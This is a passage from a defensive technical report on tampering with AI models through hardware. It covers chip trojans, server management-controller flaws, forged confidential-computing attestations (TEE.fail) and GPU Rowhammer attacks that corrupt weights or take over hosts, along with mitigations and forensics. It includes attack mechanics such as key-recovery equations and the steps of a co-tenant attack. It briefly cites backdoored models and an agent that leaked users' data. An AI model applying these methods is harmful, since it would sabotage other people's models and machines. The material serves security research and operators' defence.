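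The best replacement is the latest version from before the suspected tampering, with the later training repeated on data the company has rechecked. If no trusted version exists and the company cannot do without the agent, it should keep the restrictions from the first step and have separate software check each command. These checks don't need the weights or the training data, but they can miss an attack that looks like normal work. *SilentCall* (2026) cites a case where several filtering tools failed to stop an agent that leaked users' information through what looked like ordinary document searches.

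## Buying, shipping and housing the hardware

A model with clean weights can still give answers an attacker chose if someone has altered the computer that runs it. Many people handle a server before it processes its first request, and several of them install its firmware, the built-in software that starts a device and controls its parts.

| Stage | Who can touch the hardware | What they could alter |
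|---|---|---|
| Chip design | Engineers, suppliers of ready-made circuit blocks, makers of design software | The circuit |
| Manufacture | The chip factory and its contractors | The circuit |
| Assembly | Board makers, firmware suppliers | Components, firmware |
| Shipping | Carriers, customs officers, resellers | Components, firmware |
| Operation | Technicians, remote administrators, repair firms | Components, firmware, memory contents |
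| Disposal | Recyclers, the next owner | Parts that somebody will reuse |

Someone who tampers with a chip's design affects every copy sold. A dishonest technician affects far fewer machines but can choose which ones, and needs much less skill.

### Hardware trojans

A hardware trojan is a malicious change to a circuit. It usually stays inactive until a trigger arrives, so the chip passes ordinary tests.

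The simplest way to change a classifier's answer is to interfere with its last step, where the system gives each label a score and picks the highest. The attacker can ignore the rest of the network. Suppose a car's camera system scores a stop sign at 9.1 for "stop" and 4.2 for "speed limit". A circuit that adds 6 to the second score raises it to 10.2, and the system mistakes the stop sign for a speed-limit sign.

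*FINN-Tro* (2026) describes a trojan of this kind on a real chip. FINN is a program that turns a trained network into a circuit design. The researchers added the trojan to the code that FINN generated for the last layer, and left the model and its weights unchanged. The trojan could raise or lower a score, or swap two. A counter triggered it, so a test that ended too early would have missed it. No check in the design process caught the change, and the chip ran at almost normal speed.

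An attacker can also split a backdoor between the model and the chip. In *HAMLOCK* (2025), the trigger causes unusually high values in a few of the altered model's neurons, but these values alone do not change its output. One circuit added to the chip detects the values, and another changes the model's final scores. Because the weights contain only part of the backdoor, the attack got past leading methods for scanning models.

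These circuits can be tiny. *Input-Triggered Hardware Trojan Attack on Spiking Neural Networks* (2025) describes one in a chip that recognises the suits of playing cards. Once the trojan was triggered, the network always answered "hearts". The trojan increased the number of logic blocks from 44,704 to 44,766, an increase of 0.14%, and power use from 3.516 to 3.517 watts. Its size does not depend on the size of the network, so it would be an even smaller share of a larger chip.

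#### How inspectors look for them

Inspectors can run a chip and check its outputs, but this misses rare triggers for the same reason that testing a model does. They can also compare its power use with that of a trusted chip, but the card-reading trojan raised power use by only 0.03%, which is probably less than the normal variation between two good chips.

The most thorough method is to strip a chip layer by layer, photograph it with an electron microscope and compare the pictures with the design files. *Red Team vs. Blue Team* (Puschner et al., 2023) tested this on four finished chips. One group introduced 40 small differences between the chips and their design files, and the other group found 37. The three it missed were all on the chip with the smallest features, and current AI chips have much smaller features than that.

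This inspection destroys the chip, so it can only cover a sample. It also compares the chip with its design files, which a company that buys GPUs does not have, and it cannot reveal a trojan that was already in the design.

#### Confirmed cases and disputed allegations

All the trojans described above are research demonstrations. There seems to be no publicly confirmed case of a malicious circuit in a commercial AI chip, although a successful one would be hard to find.

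In 2018 Bloomberg Businessweek reported that Chinese operatives had added tiny spy chips to server motherboards made by Supermicro, and that the boards had reached Apple and Amazon. All three companies denied it, and the US Department of Homeland Security said it had no reason to doubt their statements. Bloomberg stood by its reporting, but nobody has publicly produced an altered board.

In 2025 China's internet regulator accused NVIDIA of building kill switches and tracking functions into its chips. The accusation centred on the H20, a chip made for China, according to heise online's *Nvidia's response to China*. NVIDIA denied it in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, writing that its GPUs "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors". At the time, US politicians were proposing to require location tracking in exported AI chips, as CPO Magazine reports, but those proposals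 are not evidence that the chips already have it.

The evidence of tampering during shipping is stronger. In 2014 the journalist Glenn Greenwald published a leaked 2010 document from the US National Security Agency. It describes staff intercepting network equipment on its way to customers, installing surveillance implants and sending it on.

### The computer that controls the server

Most servers contain a second computer, the baseboard management controller, which lets staff manage the server remotely. It has its own processor, memory and software, and it runs whenever the server is plugged in, even if the server is switched off. Because this controller can take over the main computer, an attacker rarely needs to alter a circuit.

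According to *Lights Out* (Moore, 2026), a single login to a controller gives access to the server's keyboard and screen, power switch, firmware updates and choice of startup disk. An intruder could therefore start the server from a disk image that contains an altered model. On some machines the controller can also read and write a 16-megabyte section of the server's main memory without the operating system detecting it.

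#### The AMI flaw

One of the most serious recent flaws is CVE-2024-54085, in the MegaRAC controller software that AMI supplies to many server makers. Eclypsium, a firmware security company, disclosed it in March 2025. Eclypsium's *A Historic First* explains that an outsider could log in as an administrator without a password by making a request look as if it came from the server itself. Greenbone reports that the attack worked on three makes of server, including the HPE Cray XD670, which is designed for training AI models. An attacker could alter the firmware or damage components by raising their voltage.

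According to NIST's *CVE-2024-54085*, the US cybersecurity agency CISA added the flaw on 25 June 2025 to its list of flaws that attackers are known to have used. It was the first controller flaw on the list. CISA did not identify the victims, and there seems to be no public evidence that anyone used the flaw to alter a model.

Besides the main controller, some AI servers have a second one for the GPU board. GCVE's *CVE-2025-23337* (2025) describes a flaw in NVIDIA's GB200, GB300 and B300 systems that could let an administrator of the main controller take over the second. NVIDIA's own researchers found 18 flaws in data-centre controller firmware and built nine working attacks, according to the company's *Analyzing Baseboard Management Controllers to Secure Data Center Infrastructure*.

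#### Why reinstalling the server may not help

The controller keeps its software on a separate chip, so malware there survives when staff reinstall the operating system or replace the disks. A firmware update may not remove it either, because staff usually rely on the controller itself to report which version it is running. Moore cites iLOBleed, malware discovered on HPE servers in 2021, which faked firmware upgrades and stayed in place. In 2019 Eclypsium showed that malicious controller firmware on a rented server could remain after the server passed to another customer.

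Some controllers also fail to check new firmware properly. *Supermicro server motherboards can be infected with unremovable malware* describes a flaw that remained because Supermicro's first fix was incomplete. Attackers who broke into a server that distributes updates could replace an update with a malicious version that the controller would accept.

Keeping controllers off the internet blocks many of these attacks, but Moore's 2026 scan found 83,659 that anyone could reach. TechSpot reports that nearly 29% of 126,761 controllers on companies' private networks had at least one critical flaw. runZero's *Lights Out BMC Research* advises owners to put controllers on a separate management network, restrict who can connect to it and install fixes promptly.

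### Confidential computing

A customer who rents a server cannot inspect its controller or watch the technicians who work on it. Confidential computing is meant to let the customer use the machine without trusting its owner. The usual process has four steps.

1. The chip's maker gives each processor a secret signing key.
2. The customer's software runs in a protected area called a trusted execution environment (TEE). The processor encrypts this area's memory, so the machine's owner sees only scrambled data.
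3. The processor hashes the software it has loaded and signs a statement containing the hashes. This is the attestation.
4. The customer checks the signature and the hashes, and only then sends the data or weights.

NVIDIA added this protection to its GPUs with the Hopper generation (Gu, Stephen and colleagues, 2025, *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified*). NVIDIA runs a service that checks the GPU's signed report together with one from the server's main Intel or AMD processor.

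Attestation would help the hospital that rents GPUs for its X-ray system. An administrator who loaded a different operating system would change the hashes, and the hospital could refuse to send its model. But *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, a 2026 presentation, shows that some control data passing between NVIDIA's driver and the GPU is unencrypted. And attestation cannot detect poisoned weights if the customer supplies them.

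### TEE.fail

In October 2025 Chuang, Seto and colleagues showed in *TEE.fail* that someone with access to a server could forge these attestations cheaply. They used an interposer, a device that fits between a memory module and its slot on the motherboard and records the data passing between them. Earlier work had put the cost of such equipment at about $170,000, but they built theirs for under $1,000 with second-hand parts, tweezers and a soldering iron.

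The interposer records only encrypted data, but Intel's and AMD's server processors encrypt memory in a repetitive way. The encrypted value depends on three things:

C = E(key, address, data)

If the processor writes the same data to the same address twice, the same encrypted value appears both times. An observer cannot decrypt the value but can tell that the data was the same.

The team used these matches to steal a signing key from Intel's attestation system. Each signature requires a fresh secret number, k. To speed up the arithmetic, the software stores a table of precomputed values and looks one up for every few bits of k. The researchers recorded the encrypted form of each table entry, then matched it with the values the processor fetched. With a 16-entry table, for example, each match reveals four bits of k, so 64 matches reveal a 256-bit k.

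Anyone who knows k can calculate the long-term signing key d from the signature:

d = (s·k − h) / r (mod n)

Here r and s are the two parts of the signature, h is the hash of the signed statement and n is a public constant. The team needed only one signature, plus control of the operating system, which the owner of a machine already has.

With d, they could sign any attestation. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a review by an engineer at the blockchain company Ritual, reports that one forged attestation contained nonsensical hashes and still passed at Intel's highest trust level.

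The researchers bypassed NVIDIA's protection by presenting a genuine attestation from a GPU in another computer as if it came from their own, and combining it with the Intel attestation they had broken. They did this without extracting a key from a GPU. Their software then passed the check while running with no protection. A dishonest rental company could use the same method while running an altered model.

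Battering RAM, a related attack from a few weeks earlier, changes memory directly. Keysight's *DRAM Interposer Attacks on Confidential Computing* explains that it uses a device costing less than $50 to make two memory addresses lead to the same place. The researchers used the device to copy the encrypted hash of a legitimate system over that of a backdoored one, and AMD's processor then attested that the backdoored system was genuine. The attack works only with DDR4, an older type of memory than the DDR5 that TEE.fail can attack.

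#### The makers' reply

The chip makers do not dispute the results. According to *TEE.fail* (2025), Intel repeated that its protection is not meant to stop such physical attacks. *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) reports that AMD planned no fix for the same reason. NVIDIA also excludes physical attacks, according to *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses*.

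Chuang and colleagues answer that many customers use the technology because they do not want to trust whoever runs the machine. Schneier (2025) agrees in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* that physical access is "exactly the threat model secure enclaves are supposed to secure against".

The attack is a much greater problem for customers who rent machines from providers they don't know. The Ritual engineer points out that an attacker at a large cloud company would have to get past armed guards and biometric locks, fit the device to a running system and leave without being caught, whereas at a small rental company the attacker might own the building.

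#### What has changed since

Intel has told the researchers that it cannot fix the encryption in existing processors with a software update. *TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026) concludes that waiting for better hardware is not realistic for now. Customers have instead begun to ask for proof of who holds the machine.

Ordinary attestation does not prove that a machine is in a particular data centre. At the time of the Ritual engineer's review, Google published the firmware for its protected cloud machines, so someone could run it on a home computer and get an attestation that looked the same as one from Google's data centre.

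Intel addresses this with the Platform Ownership Endorsement, a statement in which the owner signs the machine's unique identifier. *A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)* (Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney, 2026), published in July, sets out a draft format. AMD already had a similar arrangement for cloud companies. Sakurai's version works across several makes of processor and adds about five milliseconds to a check.

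These endorsements work even if an attacker has stolen a signing key from another machine, because the maker's certificate links each key to a particular chip. A key stolen from a chip outside the guarded data centre will not match the list of chips inside it. But Sakurai assumes that nobody tampered with the listed machines before delivery and that no attacker can reach them afterwards.

*Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes another attack, in which researchers used software alone to extract the secret behind AMD's attestation keys from its older EPYC Milan processors. A dishonest administrator might be able to do this without entering the building, which weakens the case for relying on guards.

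### Devices in the attacker's hands

Cars, drones and cameras run AI models with no guard nearby. Their owners may want to alter them, and a thief or an enemy who captures one can spend as long as necessary tampering with it. An attacker can also buy several and break some while practising.

Attackers can compromise a device through fault injection, which means disturbing a chip at a precise moment to cause an error, for example with a brief drop in voltage or a laser pulse. If the error occurs while the chip is checking a signature, the device may accept unauthorised software.

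In December 2023 Christian Werling, Niclas Kühnapfel and Hans Niklas Jacob of the Technical University of Berlin demonstrated this on Autopilot, the computer that runs Tesla's driver assistance. According to Der Spiegel, they used about €600 of equipment to drop the voltage by 560 millivolts. This gave them full control of the computer, and they extracted code, user data and the secret key it uses to identify itself to Tesla's servers. They did not alter how a car drove, but someone with the same control could replace the software or the model.

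If a manufacturer trains new models on recordings from its customers' vehicles, an attacker with a stolen key like this one might also be able to submit false recordings that appear to come from a real car.

Someone holding a device can also restore an old copy of its memory, perhaps to bring back a flaw that an update had fixed. Some computers prevent this with a counter that can only go up, which reveals when the memory is out of date. *Hello Again* (2026) describes a custom circuit board, used on a Framework laptop, that bypasses such counters. It found that a weakness in AMD's design allowed the attack even when the memory chip had no flaw. The attack targeted the laptop's PIN check, not an AI system, but a drone or camera that relies on the same parts could have the same weakness.

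Manufacturers cannot prevent all of this, but they can limit the damage by giving every device its own keys, so that an attacker who breaks into one cannot use its keys on the others, and by cancelling the keys of any device reported stolen.

### Procedures from purchase to disposal

Buyers can start by choosing suppliers who can trace their parts. Intel offers a separate manufacturing route through countries it considers secure, with a digital record for the customer. Tracing makes it harder to slip in a counterfeit chip, but it does not reveal a flaw in a genuine product, and AMI's flawed controller software reached customers through reputable companies. Spare parts need the same care, because Moore found that the internal connection between a server's components accepts whatever is plugged into it. A second-hand network card with malicious firmware could use that connection to attack the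 controller.

Before shipping, the supplier can put numbered seals on the crate and the server's case, photograph them and send the photographs separately. The buyer's staff then compare the seals with the photographs on arrival. Seals do not show what happened before the supplier applied them, and a skilled attacker may be able to copy one, so the buyer should also read the firmware directly from its memory chips and compare the hashes with the manufacturer's, instead of relying on the version number the controller reports.

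#### Measuring firmware at start-up

A server can check its own firmware each time it starts. Before running each piece of software, it hashes the piece and combines the result with a running total, R, in a protected chip:

R_new = H(R_old, H(next piece))

H is the hash function. Changing any piece changes the final total, and malware that starts later cannot reset that total. The owner compares it with the expected value before letting the machine load a model.

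This detects changes only to the pieces the server hashes. The Ritual engineer cites BadAML, an attack that hides malicious code in the hardware description a cloud company gives to a customer's system. In Google's cloud at the time, the customer had no signed reference values to check this description against.

A matching total also does not rule out a flaw in the genuine firmware. In October 2026 researchers disclosed such a flaw, rated 9.5 out of 10 for severity, in start-up firmware that most of the world's server makers use, according to Slashdot's *Code-Execution Flaw In UEFI Firmware Threatens Most Servers On Planet Earth* (2026). A start-up check will not detect an interposer that only records memory traffic, or bits that software flips later.

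#### Two-person access

A data centre can require two people to be present whenever someone opens a server. The rule helps only if an attacker cannot choose the pair. Suppose two of 200 technicians have taken bribes. They can work together every time if technicians choose their own partners, but if a computer picks each pair at random, the chance that it picks both of them for a particular job is 1 in 19,900.

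The two-person rule does not cover people who log in remotely, so changes to controller firmware should also need a second person's approval. The rule also doesn't help if the second person can't recognize an interposer. Photographs of the correct interior would make an extra board easier to spot.

#### Disposal

Before a server leaves the site, staff should erase or destroy every part that stores data. This includes the controller's memory chip, which a disk-wiping program does not touch and which may hold passwords for the management network. When a machine comes back from repair, the company should treat it as a new delivery.

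The company should also cancel the machine's keys and ownership endorsement. Sakurai's system has a revocation list for this purpose. If the company forgets, a buyer could fit an interposer to the old server at home and still convince customers that it belongs to a trusted data centre.

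## Running AI on processors shared with strangers

Unlike TEE.fail and the other attacks that require physical access to the machine, Rowhammer requires only permission to run a program on it, which cloud companies sell to the public. The attacker's program reads its own part of the memory so rapidly that bits flip in a neighbouring part that it isn't allowed to access.

### How Rowhammer flips bits

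A memory chip stores each bit as an electrical charge in a cell, and the cells sit in rows. Whenever a program reads a cell, the chip activates the whole row, which makes cells in nearby rows leak a little charge. Cells also leak on their own, so the chip regularly refreshes every row. In GDDR6, the memory in many workstation GPUs, each row is refreshed at least once every 32 milliseconds. If a program activates a row many thousands of times between refreshes, a nearby cell can lose enough charge to change its value.

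Memory chips have a defence called target row refresh, which looks for rows that programs activate unusually often and refreshes their neighbours early. It can track only a limited number of rows, so attackers also read many decoy rows, and the chip often refreshes the decoys' neighbours instead of those of the rows used in the attack.

For about a decade, researchers studied Rowhammer mainly in the memory of main processors. In *GPUHammer*, Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025) caused the first Rowhammer bit flips on a discrete GPU, which has its own memory. That memory takes about four times as long to respond as a main processor's, so a single sequence of reads was too slow, and the researchers had to run many in parallel. They caused eight flips in about half a gigabyte of an NVIDIA RTX A6000's 48 gigabytes.

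### Why sharing a GPU exposes a model

A cloud company can rent one GPU to several customers by letting their programs take turns. While one program runs, the other customers' data can stay in memory. The GPU gives each program its own set of addresses and blocks access to everything else, but two customers' data may still occupy neighbouring rows of the same memory chip.

An attack on another customer's model has three stages.

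1. The attacker hammers rows in their own share of the memory and notes which cells flip.
2. The attacker gives up the memory that contains a suitable cell, at a moment when the GPU is likely to reassign it to the victim.
3. Once the victim's weights are there, the attacker hammers the neighbouring rows, which still belong to the attacker.

The flip changes only the copy of the model in GPU memory, so checking the file on disk will not reveal it.

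The University of Toronto's *How three U of T researchers discovered a GPU vulnerability* describes operators of shared cloud systems, rather than home or office users, as the most at risk. But later attacks used an ordinary program to take over the machine it ran on, so a company that runs untrusted code on its own GPU also has reason to worry.

### What one flip does to a weight

The 16-bit floating-point format called FP16 divides each number into one sign bit s, five exponent bits e and ten fraction bits f. For most numbers, the value is:

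value = (−1)ˢ × 2^(e − 15) × (1 + f/1024)

A weight of 0.5 is 2⁻¹, so its exponent is 14, or 01110 in binary. Flipping the top bit gives 11110, which is 30:

2^(30 − 15) = 2¹⁵ = 32,768

The weight is now 65,536 times as large. Flipping its lowest fraction bit instead would change it from 0.5 to about 0.5005, which would almost certainly make no difference. Bfloat16, the format of the 39-digit weight in the earlier example, has eight exponent bits, so flipping the top one does even more damage.

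One huge weight can ruin a network because each artificial neuron multiplies its inputs by weights and adds up the results. If a neuron adds 500 products that normally lie between −1 and 1, a product in the thousands outweighs the other 499 combined. Later layers then receive a number that depends very little on most of the image.

A random bit flip in a model's weights usually does much less harm than a targeted one. Only one of a weight's 16 bits is the top exponent bit, and it is 0 in any weight smaller than 2 in magnitude, so the attacker needs a memory cell that flips from 0 to 1. The attacker therefore looks for a suitable cell before trying to get the victim's weights placed there.

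In the GPUHammer experiments, a single flip of this kind cut an image model's accuracy from 80% to 0.1%, which is no better than guessing among the 1,000 labels such models normally choose from. Across five well-known image classifiers, accuracy fell by 56 to 80 percentage points.

Anyone who checked the answers would soon notice such a failure, so GPUHammer is better suited to sabotage than to secret control. More precise flips could be harder to notice. In *GPUThor*, a later paper from the same group, Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026) cite a study in which three of them and other researchers jailbroke language models with at most 25 chosen flips. They also cite another team that planted a backdoor in a neural network with one flip.

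### From damaged weights to control of the machine

In 2026 three more attacks, GDDRHammer, GeForge and GPUBreach, used bit flips to gain control of the computer itself. They targeted the page tables, which record where each program's data is in physical memory. The GPU uses these tables to keep programs apart.

Suppose an entry in the attacker's page table points to one of the attacker's own blocks of memory. Flipping a bit in that entry makes it point somewhere else. If the attacker has arranged for another page table to be there, the attacker's program can edit that table to give itself access to all of the GPU's memory.

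*GPUBreach* (Lin, Yan and colleagues, 2026) used this access to steal encryption keys and read a language model's weights. It also altered one instruction in a mathematical library running on the GPU, which cut models' accuracy from as much as 80% to zero. The weights stayed the same, so checking only the weights would not have detected the change.

A GPU can also read and write the main processor's memory. A component called the IOMMU limits which parts the GPU can reach, and GDDRHammer and GeForge work only when this protection is off. Schneier on Security's *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips* (2026) notes that the computer's start-up settings leave it off by default. Tom's Hardware attributes this default to compatibility problems.

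GPUBreach worked even with the IOMMU turned on. The IOMMU has to let the GPU access some data that it shares with its driver, the software that runs on the main processor and controls the GPU. The researchers corrupted that data. The driver treated the corrupted data as valid and wrote to parts of memory that the GPU could not reach directly. This gave an ordinary program full administrative control of the host machine.

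### What error correction can and cannot repair

In July 2025, NVIDIA advised turning on ECC, which stopped all four of these attacks. ECC stores extra check bits with each block of data and uses them to find errors when a program reads the block.

A simple code shows why this has limits. Suppose a memory stores each bit as four copies, so the only valid patterns are 0000 and 1111. When the memory reads an invalid pattern, it changes that pattern to the nearest valid one.

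| Flips | What 0000 might become | What the memory does |
|---|---|---|
| One | 0001 | Correctly restores 0000 |
| Two | 0011 | Reports an error, because both valid patterns are equally near |
| Three | 0111 | Wrongly "restores" 1111 |

GPU memory uses far fewer check bits per byte of data but has the same three cases. Lin and colleagues infer that each 16-byte block on the A6000 has one byte of check bits. The memory repairs one flip in a block, detects two but cannot repair them, and may treat three as a single flip somewhere else. In the one triple flip they found with ECC on, the memory changed a fourth bit, which had been correct, and counted the event as a successful repair.

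ECC slows GPUs with this type of memory by up to 10% and takes up about 6% of the memory. On a 48-gigabyte GPU, that is about 3 gigabytes, or room for 1.5 billion 16-bit weights. In the GPUBreach paper, Lin and colleagues report that two unnamed cloud providers left ECC off by default on the A6000 and A4000 GPUs they rented out. Their customers had no protection even against the weaker attacks unless they turned ECC on themselves.

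### GPUThor

GPUThor, which the Toronto group published in August 2026, causes so many flips that some blocks get two or three. Earlier attacks on GPUs read the important row about as often as each decoy, which gave that row roughly 17,000 activations between refreshes. That was only slightly more than they needed, because the weakest cells took between 12,300 and 15,800 activations to flip, depending on the GPU.

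Reading the important row more often is difficult because a GPU merges repeated requests for the same row. Lin and colleagues found a way to keep the requests separate. They also found that the chip's defence acts only about once every 72 refresh intervals, which let them spread the decoys over a longer pattern. They achieved up to 110,000 activations between refreshes.

The researchers tested four types of workstation GPU with ECC off, hammering four sections of memory, called banks, for 24 hours each. The last two columns show the number of 16-byte blocks with two or three bit flips.

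| GPU | Flips per gigabyte | Double flips | Triple flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTX A5000 | 377,552 | 306 | 2 |
| RTX A6000 | 114,488 | 53 | 0 |
| RTX A4500 | 75,024 | 15 | 0 |
| RTX A4000 | 72,768 | 13 | 0 |

The best earlier attack, GDDRHammer, caused 758 flips per gigabyte on the A6000, and GPUHammer caused 16. Even on the A5000, GPUThor flipped only about one bit in 23,000, but an attacker needs very few flips. With GPUThor, taking over a machine without ECC took about a minute on each type of GPU, compared with almost 22 hours on the A6000 using GPUHammer's hammering method.

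#### Results with ECC on

The researchers could test GPUThor against ECC only on the A6000, which they owned. They rented the other three GPU types from a provider that did not let customers turn ECC on. The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* (2026) is therefore wrong that the attack took over all four types with ECC on. The article also counts the 387 double flips as if they had occurred with ECC on.

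With ECC on, four banks of the A6000 produced 94 errors that the GPU detected but could not repair, and one silent error. That averages 23.5 unrepaired errors per day of hammering, or about one an hour. The Hacker News' *New GPUThor Rowhammer Defeats ECC on NVIDIA RTX A6000* (2026) reports one every two hours, based on a single bank. Lin and colleagues estimate that the A5000 would have one every 20 minutes.

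Each unrepaired error stops every program on these GPUs until someone resets them. If a reset takes 0.3 hours, as one study of cloud systems found, and the next error comes about 1.02 hours later, the share of time lost is:

0.3 / (0.3 + 1.02) ≈ 23%

An attacker could therefore keep a shared GPU out of service for about five and a half hours a day without changing anyone's answers.

The researchers also gained full control of the host machine in two ways. The silent error was more useful because the GPU kept running with a corrupted page table. They could then use the GPUBreach method, which works with the IOMMU on.

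The other method used an error that the GPU had detected. The GPU took about 10 milliseconds to stop the attacker's program, but the program needed less than one to take over the host. The method worked only with the IOMMU off. Of the 94 detected errors, 26 were in suitable positions.

Finding a usable set of flips took about four days, and the final attack took less than two minutes. Lin and colleagues demonstrated it on a machine with one user, so they did not show that a cloud customer could take over a shared GPU with ECC on. Their search covered only about 1% of the A6000's memory. A longer search might well find more silent errors, but one example is too few to estimate how many.

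### Which GPUs are at risk

All the successful GPUThor tests used NVIDIA Ampere-generation workstation GPUs with GDDR6 memory. The researchers tested one gigabyte of memory on each of the other GPUs and found no bit flips.

| Memory | GPUs with no flips |
|---|---|
| GDDR6 | RTX 3080 Mobile, A10, L4, L40, the newer "Ada" workstation series |
| GDDR6X | RTX 4090 |
| HBM2 | A30 |

The memory type alone does not explain the difference, since the A10 has GDDR6 and the same processor design as the A6000. The A10's memory may have a better defence, or cells that are harder to disturb. According to The Next Web, the researchers found no bit flips on GDDR7 either, but their paper lists no GDDR7 test and leaves GDDR7 to future work.

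The risk to large server GPUs is unsettled. The A100 and H100, which many AI companies use, have high-bandwidth memory (HBM), and nobody appears to have produced Rowhammer flips on either. NVIDIA also reported no flips on HBM2e, according to The Next Web. But the GPUHammer paper cites laboratory tests in which HBM2 chips needed about 20,000 activations to flip a bit, and GPUThor can achieve far more than that on GDDR6.

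The A100's ECC would have the same weakness if an attacker found a way to cause triple flips on it. The A100 can confine a detected error to the program affected, which would protect other customers from crashes but not from silent errors. Newer memory, such as HBM3 and GDDR7, also corrects errors inside the chip. According to TechSpot's *Nvidia workstation GPUs fall to first-ever GDDR6 Rowhammer bit-flip attack*, Hopper and Blackwell GPUs with this feature turn it on automatically. Researchers have got past similar protection in DDR5, a type of memory used by main processors, so it may not be enough on GPUs either.

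The GPUThor team planned to release its attack code on 15 November 2026, but there seems to be no public confirmation that it did. The code for GPUBreach is public. No criminals are known to have used any of these GPU attacks, although a victim could easily mistake an attack for faulty equipment.

### Operating a GPU safely

No software update can fully fix the problem, because the weakness is in the memory chips. Future memory could count how often each row is activated, or use a stronger error-correcting code that repairs several flipped bits, with some loss of speed and space. Until then, operators have to combine several partial protections.

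OSG (2026), which coordinates shared computing for researchers, advises its members to start by listing their GPU models and memory types. It gives priority to GDDR6 GPUs, machines with several users, and machines that let users run any program. The operator can then take five precautions.

1. **Do not share a GPU between customers who do not trust each other.**
2. **Turn on ECC and the IOMMU**, and check that both are working.
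3. **Set alarms** for corrected errors, unrepaired errors and unexpected resets.
4. **Hash the loaded weights** regularly.
5. **Restrict untrusted programs**, even on a GPU with one customer.

Giving each customer a separate GPU prevents one from hammering memory rows next to another's weights. This may not be enough if the customers still share an operating system, since an attacker who controls the host can reach every GPU in it. Customers with valuable models should ask for a whole machine, although this costs more, particularly for a small model that would leave most of a GPU idle.

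ECC and the IOMMU work best together. ECC repairs single bit flips, and the IOMMU blocks the takeover that relies on a detected error. Neither stops the takeover that relies on a silent error, but that attack requires finding a rare triple bit flip. A customer whose provider does not offer ECC should choose another GPU or provider for important work.

#### Alarms on corrected errors

Corrected errors warn the operator before anything goes wrong. Without ECC, GPUThor caused up to 1,501 bit flips an hour on the A6000, nearly all of which ECC would have corrected. At that rate, an attack would take about 24 seconds to trigger an alarm set at ten corrected errors in an hour.

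A careful attacker could hammer more gently, and needs only a few flips after the search. But the search causes single flips, which ECC corrects and counts. The operator is therefore most likely to catch the attacker during those days of preparation, and should have someone respond to the alarm promptly.

Lin and colleagues warn that the counter becomes unreliable after a few thousand errors and then almost stops. At GPUThor's full speed, this could happen within a few hours. Operators should therefore record the count every few minutes. If a high count stops rising, the attack may still be under way. The GPU also counts a miscorrected triple flip as an ordinary repair, so operators cannot tell from the count whether the data is still correct.

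#### Hashing the weights in memory

Hashing the weights at regular intervals can reveal a change that ECC missed, and it matters most where ECC is unavailable. The loading software may rearrange the weights or convert them to another format, so a hash of the file may not match a hash of the weights in memory. The operator should therefore load the model, test it, and then hash the copy in memory to get a reference value.

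For example, a model with 13 billion 16-bit weights takes up 26 gigabytes. At 2 gigabytes a second, hashing it takes 13 seconds, so a check every ten minutes would occupy one processor core about 2% of the time. If the model answers 50 requests a second, it could still give up to 30,000 answers between a bit flip and the next check. The operator should hold back answers that affect money or safety until the next check has passed, or at least record them for review.

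Hashing each megabyte separately costs little more and shows where the change is. These 26,000 hashes would take up less than a megabyte.

A hash check on the weights does not cover the rest of the system, so it would have missed GPUBreach's change to the mathematical library. An attacker who controls the host could also falsify the result. The operator can also send the model a few fixed questions every minute and compare the answers with saved ones. This would reveal a collapse in accuracy whether the cause was in the weights or the library, but would probably miss a backdoor.

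### Telling an attack from a hardware fault

Accidental flips from radiation are usually isolated, while an ageing or badly made chip can fail repeatedly. The error message alone does not show the cause, and GPUThor can make a healthy GPU appear defective. After an unrepaired error, the GPU replaces the affected row with one of its bank's eight spares. The ninth error in a bank makes the GPU report that it qualifies for replacement under NVIDIA's warranty. On the A6000, this took less than 18 hours of hammering.

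The rate of errors is a useful first clue. Even if memory errors had caused all 419 unexpected interruptions in Meta's Llama 3 training run, that would be one per:

16,384 GPUs × 54 days / 419 ≈ 2,100 GPU-days

Hammering the A6000 caused 23.5 unrepaired errors a day, roughly 50,000 times Meta's rate. The comparison is imprecise because Meta used a different type of GPU, but hourly errors on one GPU are clearly not normal background errors, though a failing chip could also cause them.

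To separate those two causes, the operator can compare the error times with the record of which customer was using the GPU. The operator can then run an ordinary memory test with no customers on the machine, and run the suspect customer's program on a second GPU of the same type, isolated from everyone else.

| Evidence | Radiation | Failing chip | Rowhammer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors start and stop with one customer's program | Only by chance | Possible, if that program uses the bad cells | Likely |
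| Errors return in the same place | Rarely | Usually | When someone hammers the same rows again |
| Errors appear in an ordinary memory test | Rarely | Usually | Rarely |
| Errors follow the program to another GPU | No | No | Usually, if that GPU is also vulnerable |

None of these signs is conclusive alone. An attacker may stop when the program is moved, and a demanding but harmless program may cause errors on a weak chip that passes a short test. If the errors follow the program to two or three other GPUs, faulty hardware is very unlikely to be the cause.

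If a hash check fails, the operator should copy the affected block before reloading the model, then compare the copy with the approved weights, which can help identify the cause. One or two changed bits suggest a memory error, whether accidental or deliberately induced. Thousands of altered weights suggest that someone overwrote them, perhaps after taking control of the machine, or that the software loaded the wrong file.

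The operator should save the error logs and the record of running programs before resetting the GPU. If an attack seems likely, the operator should suspend the suspect customer's program, move the other customers to different machines and reload their models from approved copies. If the attacker may have controlled the host, resetting the GPU is not enough, because that control can outlast the crash. The operator then has to treat the whole machine as compromised and replace any passwords and keys stored on it.

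## How tampering leads to wrong decisions and physical harm

A flipped bit or a poisoned document hurts nobody by itself. Harm follows only if four things happen in order.

1. Someone alters data, a model or a machine.
2. The alteration changes an output that matters.
3. A person or a machine acts on that output.
4. No independent check stops the action in time.

The chance that one attempt causes harm is the product of four probabilities, each of which assumes that the earlier steps have happened:

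P(harm) = P(altered) × P(wrong output) × P(acted on) × P(not stopped)

Suppose an attacker has a 50% chance of altering a hospital's model, and the altered model gives a wrong answer about the chosen patient 90% of the time. Doctors follow 80% of these wrong answers, and later tests miss half of the resulting mistakes. The chance of harm is 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 18%. If the hospital added a test that cut the share of missed mistakes from 50% to 5%, the chance of harm would fall to 1.8%, even if nobody discovered the tampering.

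Researchers have demonstrated parts of this chain in medicine, robotics and electricity supply.

| Experiment | What changed | How far the effect went | What the researchers did not test |
|---|---|---|---|
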